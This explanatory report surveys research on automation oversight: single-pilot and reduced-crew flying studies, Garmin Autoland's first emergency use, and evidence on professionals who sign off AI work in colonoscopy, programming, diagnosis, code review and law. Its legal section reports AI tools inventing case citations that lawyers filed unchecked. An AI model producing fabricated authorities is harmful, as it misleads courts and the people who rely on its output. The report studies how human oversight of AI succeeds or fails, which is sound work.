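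The experiments suggest that problems with manual flying go beyond aircraft handling, the usual diagnosis. Casner's pilots could mostly control the aircraft, but they had more trouble keeping track of the route and diagnosing false instruments. The 2013 working group found manual handling errors in most of its accidents, and the natural remedy for those is more time at the controls. However, a pilot who hand-flies a routine approach in clear weather, with the map display on, does not practise keeping track of the route or diagnosing false instruments.

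The experiment also suggests that many pilots would have been confused as Flight 447's crew were, but few would have responded with a sustained climb. False airspeed misled all but one of the 747 pilots, yet 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning. They had an easier time in some respects, because they were in a simulator and knew they were being tested. But the result fits the BEA's review of 13 other flights, whose crews also skipped the procedure but kept control.

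The rule that American airline pilots must make three landings in 90 days also looks weak given these results. Haslbeck and Hörmann's long-haul pilots averaged between two and four landings a month, so a typical one would have made at least twice the required number. They were still clearly less accurate than their short-haul colleagues, who landed more than five times as often.

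## Tests and assessments of flying with one pilot or none

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights by jets and by any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed two ways to relax this requirement. In extended minimum-crew operations, both pilots are at the controls for take-off and landing, but for part of the cruise one sleeps while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is aboard.

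Airline pilots already spend short periods alone at the controls, when the other pilot goes to the toilet or, in Europe, takes a permitted nap of up to 45 minutes in cruise. The first proposal would extend these periods to between two and two and a half hours, so that long flights could carry fewer pilots.

A manufacturer that wants approval has to show that the flight would be as safe as it is with two pilots. That requires working out what the second pilot contributes, including things that aren't in any written procedure.

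### The European study

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace institutes to assess the risks of flying with one pilot at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined literature reviews, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They went through the events that can occur in cruise, from a routine radio call to a fire, and asked what would change if the second pilot were asleep. They found three recurring problems and no adequate solution to any of them.

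The first problem is that a lone pilot may become unable to fly. A second pilot can notice illogical inputs, closing eyes or a change of skin colour, and ask what is wrong. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacity, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Cameras can track eyelids but may fail in poor light or when the pilot wears sunglasses, and no single instrument detects every kind of impairment. Software could look for odd inputs, but even a healthy pilot may make none for a long time in cruise. Cargo flights have no flight attendants. On passenger flights, an attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average, five times the average in the simulation.

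Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite American data on pilot incapacity from 1980 to 1989. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, with all of the deaths on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a lone pilot who faints and recovers may never report it, while a crash always enters the records. Even so, 51 recoveries without a failure would have been unlikely if the second pilot failed in more than about 6 percent of such cases.

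Sleep is the second problem. Grogginess after waking, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the resting pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask. The study's own experiment, in an A320 simulator, found no effect of sleep inertia on how crews dealt with an engine fire, but it had few participants, and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

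The pilot who stays on duty may be the bigger worry. In that experiment, 80 percent of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

Cross-checking is the third problem. Software can check some predictable tasks, such as whether a pilot has shut down the correct engine after a fire. It cannot yet check most decisions, so a pilot flying alone has to check their own. Rutten and colleagues also raise the problem of toilet breaks. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits to the toilet, and the solo period may last longer. A pilot who cannot wait has to hand the aircraft to a colleague who has just woken up.

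### The captain outside the cockpit

The second experiment shows what happens to the captain's authority when the captain leaves the cockpit to rest. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the experiment, in which nine crews each made two flights in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. On each flight the captain left for a simulated rest, and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone. On one flight a passenger fell ill while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most obvious diversion airport. On the other, two hydraulic systems failed in succession. A captain called back to the cockpit had to sit for 15 minutes without touching anything or joining in decisions, to allow for sleep inertia.

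This rule meant that the first officers had to either wait for the captain while a sick passenger or a damaged aircraft flew on, or make a decision that the captain would have to answer for. In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer started a diversion without waiting for the captain to return and finish the recovery period. Four of those eight crews chose a different airport once the captain was back on duty. After the hydraulic failure, another first officer waited for the captain and flew on towards Iceland, away from the airports in Britain and Ireland. One senior first officer (SFO) said afterwards that "the diversion decision is not a SFO decision."

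The captains disliked the rule too. In 11 of the 18 runs, they started helping or deciding before the 15 minutes were up. They had been sitting in a briefing room or a coffee bar, not sleeping, so they had little reason to hold back, and a captain just woken from deep sleep might behave differently. Several still said that a fixed wait would be unworkable on a real flight. It requires the person with final authority and full responsibility for the outcome to watch somebody else decide.

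The trial also produced errors of the kind a second pilot is there to catch. One first officer chose Lisbon without noticing that it had closed, and realised this only while explaining the plan to the returning captain. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and noticed because an alarm sounded. But having two pilots does not guarantee that such errors are caught, as a captain in a different crew also chose Lisbon after missing the notice of its closure. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculation, perhaps on purpose, and flew about an hour further to a longer runway with both systems still failed.

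No crew flew the same events with both pilots in their seats throughout, so the experiment cannot show how many of these errors normal crewing would have prevented. With nine crews, Rutten and colleagues did not try to estimate how often any error would occur. Most of the first officers coped well, and all of them switched off the correct hydraulic pumps. One rated the workload close to zero, but three others rated it near the top of the scale. Several pilots said that an older Airbus would have been much harder to handle alone.

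### A failure to demonstrate safety

The study concluded that flying with one pilot in cruise could not currently be shown to have "an equivalent level of safety" to flying with two. It did not find that the practice is dangerous. The conclusion partly reflects missing information, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use, and those systems may turn out to work.

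No airline has flown this way, so there is no accident rate to compare. A trial would hardly help. ICAO's figures for 2024 imply roughly one fatal accident per four million departures, so airlines would need about 11 million flights without a fatal accident to show with reasonable confidence that a new way of flying was no worse. Regulators therefore have to reason from hazards, asking what the second pilot now protects against and what would replace that protection. This method is good for finding gaps, but it can't be used to estimate how many accidents a gap would cause.

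EASA has accepted the conclusion. In June 2026, the agency still stated on its project page that cockpit technology has to develop further before it explores whether reduced crews are feasible. It wants manufacturers to introduce a "smart cockpit", with functions that lighten the workload and monitor the crew's alertness, on flights that still have two pilots. Any later move to fewer pilots would depend on data from those flights. The agency had already moved its target date from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025).

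This order makes sense because if an incapacity detector misses a fainting pilot while a colleague is in the next seat, the colleague can take over and the airline can learn from the failure.

### Manufacturers and pilots

Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault approached EASA about letting one pilot fly alone during cruise, according to Travel Tomorrow. Airbus argues that new technology would let crews organise their time in the cockpit better. The argument has some merit, since a pilot who has slept in a bunk may be more alert at landing than one who has sat up all night. Rutten and colleagues agree that pilots would get more chances to rest, but could not say whether they would be less tired.

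Manufacturers also have a product to sell, and airlines would like to pay fewer pilots per flight. The study found that the idea would save surprisingly little money as long as the legal limits on pilots' working hours stay the same. The savings would come from allowing pilots to work longer because they can sleep in flight, which pilots in the A350 trial feared. If a flight can legally reach its destination only because one pilot sleeps on the way, waking that pilot means landing somewhere else, so a first officer will hesitate to wake them.

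The pilots' associations also have an interest, because smaller crews mean fewer jobs. The European Cockpit Association, which represents European airline pilots, warns in a position paper that reduced crews could create high risks. It wants independent regulators to scrutinise the plans and airline pilots to take part in the analysis. After the study came out, the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) called it a validation of pilots' concerns and said that safety must not yield to "commercial convenience", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

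The associations can fairly say that the study validated their concerns about specific hazards, but not their view that two pilots will always be necessary, which it did not examine. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), a medical journal article that an American pilots' union reprinted, had also warned that incapacity sensors were unavailable or unreliable. The associations could also point to Germanwings 9525, whose co-pilot waited until he was alone in the cockpit before deliberately crashing the aircraft. Solo cruise flying would leave one pilot alone at the controls for a planned period on every long flight.

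### One pilot for the whole flight

Single-pilot flying raises the same problems, but with no resting colleague to wake. Some small jets already fly with one pilot, but regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because they carry fewer people. Rutten and colleagues considered several replacements for an airliner's second pilot, including a flight attendant with some flying training, more automation, and an operator on the ground.

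All of them face the same requirement. If the only pilot collapses, the aircraft has to stay under control, choose an airport and land, and close to the ground it must start responding within moments. An airliner safe enough to fly with one pilot must therefore be able to fly with none. The pilot would then be needed only to make decisions in situations the designers did not foresee. This is an extreme form of Bainbridge's irony, because the pilot would spend nearly all of the time monitoring and then face the hardest decisions at short notice, with no colleague to consult.

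### The first emergency autoland

Small aircraft can already land themselves. Garmin's Autoland, introduced in 2019, takes over when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot may be unable to fly. It picks a suitable airport, flies there, broadcasts its position and lands.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a twin-propeller Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, told The Air Current that the emergency descent and Autoland systems engaged automatically once the cabin pressure fell too far. The aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

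The automated messages indicated that the pilots were incapacitated, but they were not. The system engaged automatically, and according to the operator's account in AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, the pilots deliberately left it in control as a "conservative judgment". ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes an FAA statement that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, so people on the ground could not easily have learned who was making the decisions.

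Whichever of the two pilots was in command over Aspen was still in command on the runway, because the American rule gives final authority to the pilot in command and has no provision for passing it to a machine. That pilot would probably have had to justify leaving Autoland engaged if the landing had gone badly. The operator thanked the pilots for their "exceptional judgment", as quoted in AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025).

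The flight is good evidence that the system can land an aircraft after a real failure, and it would presumably have done so even if both pilots had been unconscious. But one success is weak evidence of how reliable the system is, because a system that failed one time in five would still have an 80 percent chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

### One remote pilot and several aircraft

Some companies want to move pilots to the ground and have each one look after several aircraft. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* describes this as "one pilot to many" and mentions a version in which a group of people manages a larger group of aircraft.

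Nobody can properly supervise the autopilots of ten aircraft at once, so most tasks would have to fall into those of the framework's four categories in which the automation works without supervision. The remote pilot would still have to step in when the automation couldn't cope with the conditions, and two aircraft might need help at the same time. Suppose that each of ten aircraft needs the pilot's full attention 2 percent of the time, independently of the others. Two or more would then need it at once about 1.6 percent of the time, or 23 minutes a day. In practice the demands would not be independent, because a storm that closes an airport affects every aircraft heading there.

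The remaining option is to automate tasks fully, which would leave the remote pilot with few ways to deal with unforeseen events. The FAA does not yet have a method for deciding which knowledge and skills such a pilot could do without.

An airline captain commands one aircraft and almost always shares its fate. A remote pilot with ten aircraft and two simultaneous emergencies has to decide which aircraft to neglect, leaving its passengers with a commander in name only. If a group shares the fleet, it may be unclear who commands each aircraft. The FAA wants one organisation to take responsibility for the whole system, including ground stations and outside suppliers. That would settle who answers for the design, but someone would still need final authority over each flight and enough time to use it.

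## Studies of professionals who sign off work done by AI

A remote pilot with ten aircraft may not have time to monitor any of them properly. Professionals who sign off AI work can have a similar problem, because the software produces code, drafts and diagnoses faster than they can check them. Unlike a pilot, they can usually take more time, as when a lawyer waits until the next day to file a document. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether professionals use that time to check the work, and whether they can find the errors when they do.

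### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for growths called polyps. Some are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can now mark anything in the video that looks like a polyp, but the doctor still decides what to remove.

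In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors who had started using such a system found fewer adenomas when they worked without it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of this kind. The 2025 study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4 percent). If AI caused the whole fall, about one in 17 of those later patients had adenomas that the doctors missed but would previously have found.

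The study was observational. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to work with or without AI. Other changes between the periods, such as the season, the mix of patients or an existing trend, could have contributed to the effect. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded (an odds ratio of 0.69, where 1 would mean no change). The date of the examination determined whether a colonoscopy used AI, which makes it less likely that doctors kept the easy cases for one method.

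Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully after getting used to a system that pointed polyps out. Three months is a short time in which to forget how to recognise a polyp. Gan and Gan also note that the study's design cannot separate lost skill from reduced effort. The patient is worse off either way, but extra training would do more for lost skill than for reduced effort.

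A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6, plus 7 with less experience |
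| When they measured unaided work | While the doctors were using AI for other patients | After taking the AI away |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection by experienced doctors, before and after AI | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The two results conflict less than they seem to. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would still produce a gap this wide about 7 times in 100. The timing also differed. In Norway, the experienced doctors' examinations in the last phase came on average about four months after their examinations with AI, so they had time to return to old habits. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be good news for training, but it would do little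 for a patient whose doctor uses AI most days and must manage without it when the system fails.

The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, and a doctor who does not rely on an aid has less to lose when it is removed. The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI. After the AI was removed, their rate was 36.3 percent, which was not significantly different from the original rate once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients.

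Aviation has no equivalent of either study, because the experiments on airline pilots' manual skill did not follow the same people over time.

### Learning to program with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with an unfamiliar task. They gave 52 developers two exercises in Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Half the developers, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

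The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the experiment. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups' scores differed most on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. Someone who reviews AI code needs this skill more than the ability to write code quickly.

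How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a lot. Those who generated code and then questioned the assistant until they understood it averaged 86 percent, compared with 39 percent for those who delegated the whole task and 24 percent for those who repeatedly asked the AI to fix their errors. But Shen and Tamkin sorted the 26 AI users into six patterns, so each average comes from about four people. Participants also chose their own way of working, so those who asked questions may have been more able or curious to begin with.

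The quiz came straight after the exercises and covered a new subject, so it measured failure to learn rather than the loss of an old skill. A second experiment is closer to sign-off because it tested whether people understood code they had submitted. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a simple web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly and showed them each edit to accept or reject. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

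Students with the agent submitted more accurate programs but did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and did. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. Those who accepted edits automatically or pasted in the instructions tended to understand their code least. With the agent, weaker programmers handed in work as accurate as stronger programmers did but understood it less. An employer could not tell from the finished program alone which of them was fit to approve it.

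The participants were students working for course credit, and no employer or customer depended on the game. Professionals may read more carefully when a fault could have consequences for them. Still, these two experiments are the best direct evidence so far for Bainbridge's worry about later generations of operators.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Experts who have kept their skills can still approve a wrong answer if the AI's suggestion persuades them. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received six correct recommendations, and the other received three correct ones and three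 in which the researchers had planted errors.

The doctors who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic accuracy, and those who received some wrong ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower with wrong advice. But the comparison group was receiving good advice, which may have raised its score. The trial therefore measures the difference between good and bad advice, not how much worse the doctors did than they would have done alone.

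A larger American experiment did include a baseline without AI. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia too readily in the very old. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this drop, even though some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease.

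Neither experiment involved real patients, and the researchers planted far more errors than a good system would make. A clinician who meets one wrong answer in a thousand might do better because each case gets more thought, but psychological research on monitoring suggests they would do worse because checking comes to seem pointless. Even so, the doctors resisted wrong advice somewhat better than the pilots in the 1998 simulator experiment, who all acted on the false fire alert.

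### A company that doubled its output

Software companies have had formal sign-off for years. A developer proposes a change to shared code in a "pull request", and a colleague normally reviews it before anyone merges it into the product. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's logs to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

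The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 by April 2026. AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same months and estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. They treat this estimate as uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. By the end, the company labelled about 90 percent of its pull requests as AI-authored.

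The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A human colleague reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI reviewer checked it | About 19% | About 84% |

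Because the total had tripled, the number of pull requests that no human colleague reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers therefore seem to have kept up their careful work and added quick approvals. But a reviewer can also read code thoroughly and approve it without comment, and the logs do not record how long anyone spent reading.

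The company's usual signs of quality barely changed. Reviewers merged 91 percent of pull requests at first and 85 percent later, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. This is poor evidence that review remained effective, because the merge rate measures how often reviewers approve, and it would have risen if they had stopped reading and approved everything.

Reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, are more informative because they happen after the merge. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly, which is decent evidence against a sudden large increase in obvious faults. But a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. The figures therefore don't include security holes that nobody has found, or code that works today but will be difficult to modify next year.

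Bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, while pull requests overall grew to 1.8 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were clearing old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. The researchers conclude that they can't rule out a loss of quality, which seems right. The cockpit audits had the same difficulty with unstable approaches, where safe landings hid a weak safeguard.

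### How typical that company is

Data from elsewhere also show human review declining, but they don't show that reviewers are especially lenient with AI code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. These organisations reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave weight to individual contributors, so it may reflect which developers use AI most. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all pull requests, including those with no trace of AI.

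*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79 percent of merged pull requests by a human working with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), by contrast, found that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it examined drew more comments on average than human ones, although projects merged them faster. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month at one company, and those labelled as AI-authored also drew more comments, by about 9 percent. They took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to merging. Most likely, reviewers do look at AI code when they get to it, but its volume leaves them less attention for everything they review.

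Developers describe their own habits more favourably. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 89.8 percent of surveyed developers said they always or often verified AI-generated code. Some of that checking may happen before a developer submits a change, so review logs would not record it. But 64.2 percent named reduced understanding of the code as a problem, and the same share named loss of skill. One interviewee admitted to occasionally submitting AI code without adequate review.

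People who sign off an AI's work sometimes don't have time to check all of it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were meant to produce ideas for better software, so missed errors were not counted.

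### Feeling responsible

Aviation law assumes that people take more care over a result they must answer for, but they may not feel responsible if a machine has left them nothing to decide. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 274 non-experts. Each watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. Whenever the drone got into difficulty, the screen listed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

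In the last video, every available action led to a crash. Participants left with one option felt clearly less responsible afterwards than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less and done less to cause the crash. Among the other participants, the number of options made no significant difference. Even a narrow choice seems to preserve a sense of responsibility, at least while the options are real.

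Giving participants only one option was the only one of the four designs that improved performance, but it also reduced how responsible they felt. In the first nine videos, these participants chose correctly more often than the others because the simulated AI was always right. Removing two or four of the six options did not significantly improve performance.

The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how much others would blame them. Others may still blame an overseer who had no real choice, as in a moral crumple zone. The experiment also leaves open whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. The abstract reports no change in how responsible they considered it, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one option and six. A design that makes overseers feel less responsible might also make them check less, since the pilots who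 felt accountable in the 1998 experiment checked more.

### Lawyers who filed invented cases

Courts hold professionals to their duty whether or not they feel responsible. The leading English ruling on AI-invented citations is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, which the Divisional Court decided in June 2025 together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In *Ayinde*, a barrister's argument in a housing dispute relied on five cases that did not exist. She denied having used AI to write it. The court thought she had either deliberately included false citations or used AI and untruthfully denied it.

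In the other case, 18 of the 45 authorities that the claimant's side cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself with AI tools. His solicitor, who was supposed to protect him from such mistakes, relied on the research without checking it.

The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, and that the same duty covers research they receive from somebody else. It referred the lawyers to their regulators. It found grounds for contempt proceedings against the barrister but chose not to start them, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision. The judges added that guidance had not been enough, and that people who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure lawyers comply. Under *Ayinde*, lawyers have the same duty to check their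 research when they use AI, just as a pilot on autopilot must still look out for other aircraft under the 1949 ruling.

These lawyers could have checked, since anyone with access to a legal database can find out within minutes whether a case exists. It is harder to catch an AI's misdescription of a real case, because the lawyer has to read the judgment and know enough law to see the mistake. Courts hear only about the invented cases that a judge or an opponent notices. The rulings therefore make the duty to check clear, but we cannot tell from them how often lawyers perform it.

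### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or mark exams. A general coding assistant, or a chatbot that helps a lawyer draft documents, would not normally be classed as high-risk, so the requirement covers only part of the work described here.

Article 14 mainly requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

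Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). No enforcement record exists yet to show whether the duties work.

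Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers are to stay competent once AI does the routine work. An employer might appoint a skilled examiner who then spends five years approving the AI's marks and seldom marks a paper alone. A court could decide that "competence" means present competence, but the Act doesn't require a test or a set amount of practice. Operators of American nuclear reactors, by contrast, must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence, and must pass an operating test each year. Aviation's rule of three landings in 90 days is weak, but an inspector can check whether a pilot has met it.

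The reference to automation bias may also achieve little. Qazi's doctors had taken a course on AI and still did worse when given wrong advice, though the study had no untrained group to show whether the course had helped. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An organisation could appoint an overseer and provide a stop button and still fail that test. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poor arrangements can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

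### Measurements nobody has made

The most useful missing figure is the share of AI errors that professionals catch in ordinary work. In aviation, observers have at least sat in the cockpit on thousands of normal flights. A log of AI sign-offs can show that somebody approved a piece of work, but not whether it contained errors. Organisations could measure the share caught by planting known errors, much as airport security systems insert false images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice.

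Evidence over several years is also missing. He and colleagues followed developers for 28 months, but they measured output and review, not whether the developers could still find faults without AI. A good study would test the same doctors or programmers without AI every few months and compare them with similar colleagues who had not adopted it. Such comparison groups are becoming harder to find as AI use spreads.

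There also seems to be no field trial of sign-off itself. The drone experiment varied how much choice people had, but did not randomly assign some of them to be responsible for the result. A hospital could require half its radiologists to sign each AI-drafted report, let the other half approve reports in batches, and compare how many planted errors each group missed.

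## Arguments and models on what carries over from the cockpit to AI sign-off

Without field trials of sign-off, people who propose rules for it have mostly argued from analogy. Aviation is an obvious model because it put a responsible human in charge of capable automation decades ago. How well the model applies depends on what made the arrangement work in the cockpit, and on whether a clinic or a law firm has the same conditions.

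### AI as a copilot

Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz made an early version of the argument in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2024. Both are researchers at Microsoft, which sells AI assistants under the name Copilot. They like the metaphor because the pilot directs the copilot, makes the critical decisions and has ultimate responsibility. Their four warnings from aviation are automation bias and Bainbridge's three problems of monitoring, taking over and losing skill. They want software to keep the human clearly in charge and to show a confidence level for each answer. They also suggest that AI should sometimes check the person's work, as a spellchecker does, instead of the person checking the AI's.

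Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, apply the idea to medicine in more detail. The group includes clinicians from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital and flight-safety staff from Lufthansa. They want doctors to stop thinking of AI as an autopilot and treat it as a "digital copilot", with the clinician as the "pilot-in-command" who is accountable for the overall judgment. They argue from experience and report no new data.

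They make five recommendations. Hospitals would measure how well clinicians perform without AI and consider requiring a minimum amount of unaided work. Trainees would learn to reason independently before getting access to AI. Clinicians would have to meet a minimum standard of knowledge about AI and its limits. They would also practise in simulations where the AI fails, and departments that use it every day would have "surprise breaks" from it. Finally, clinicians would learn enough about how each tool works to know when to stop relying on it. Under a similar rule, pilots who no longer understand what the automation is doing reduce it step by step until they do.

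The recommendation to measure unaided performance is the most useful, because most doctors never have their diagnostic accuracy tested again after their specialist exams. Ong and colleagues mention one exception, the British screening programme for diabetic eye disease, which regularly tests the people who grade its images. They also suggest tracking how often clinicians agree with the AI, but that figure is hard to interpret by itself, since a clinician who agrees 99 percent of the time may have an excellent system or may have stopped checking its output. Their claim that skill decay is "predictable and reversible" goes further than the flying experiments support, because those experiments did not follow the same pilots over time.

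The copilot metaphor fits sign-off less well than it first appears. An airliner's copilot is a qualified pilot who can land the aircraft and is supposed to challenge the captain. In sign-off, the AI usually produces the draft and the person checks it, so the signatory is more like a captain acting as pilot monitoring. Crews in the accident reports monitored badly. A doctor who hears "copilot" may also expect the software to catch the doctor's mistakes, which a tool that only writes drafts does not do.

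### The FAA's objection

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* rejects the term "copilot" for AI. The agency holds that AI can perform the functions of an autopilot but "cannot be a copilot" and is not accountable for anything. The FAA's 2025 framework on automation also advises designers, pilots and operators to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant".

One reason is that describing the machine as a colleague suggests that the machine itself could be responsible, which obscures the designer's duty as well as the pilot's. The FAA argues that when a machine takes over a task from a person, responsibility for how well the task is done shifts from the operator to the designer.

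The other reason is that people may expect the system to fail the way a colleague would. A tired first officer may hesitate or sound unsure, which can alert the captain. Software gives no such warning unless somebody designs it in, and an AI report that contains an invented fact can read as fluently as a correct one. The FAA wants pilots to remember that they cannot reason or negotiate with the system.

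European regulators have chosen the opposite vocabulary, "human-AI teaming." Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that the European plan expects such teaming this decade, whereas the FAA's plan gives no dates. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) explains the European scale, which runs from software that supports the pilot to software that nobody can overrule. The critical change comes in the middle of the scale, where the system goes from carrying out tasks the pilot assigns to being able to take the initiative and negotiate with the pilot over who does what. No civil cockpit has such a system yet, but "teaming" would at least describe a real difference in how it worked.

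The FAA's argument about responsibility is stronger than its argument about users' expectations. A court can question the professional who signed a report and the company that built the software, but it can't question the software. The claim that human-sounding words mislead users is plausible, and it rests on the agency's general experience with automation. Researchers could test it with a simple experiment, giving two groups the same tool, with a human-sounding name for only one group, and counting the planted errors each group missed.

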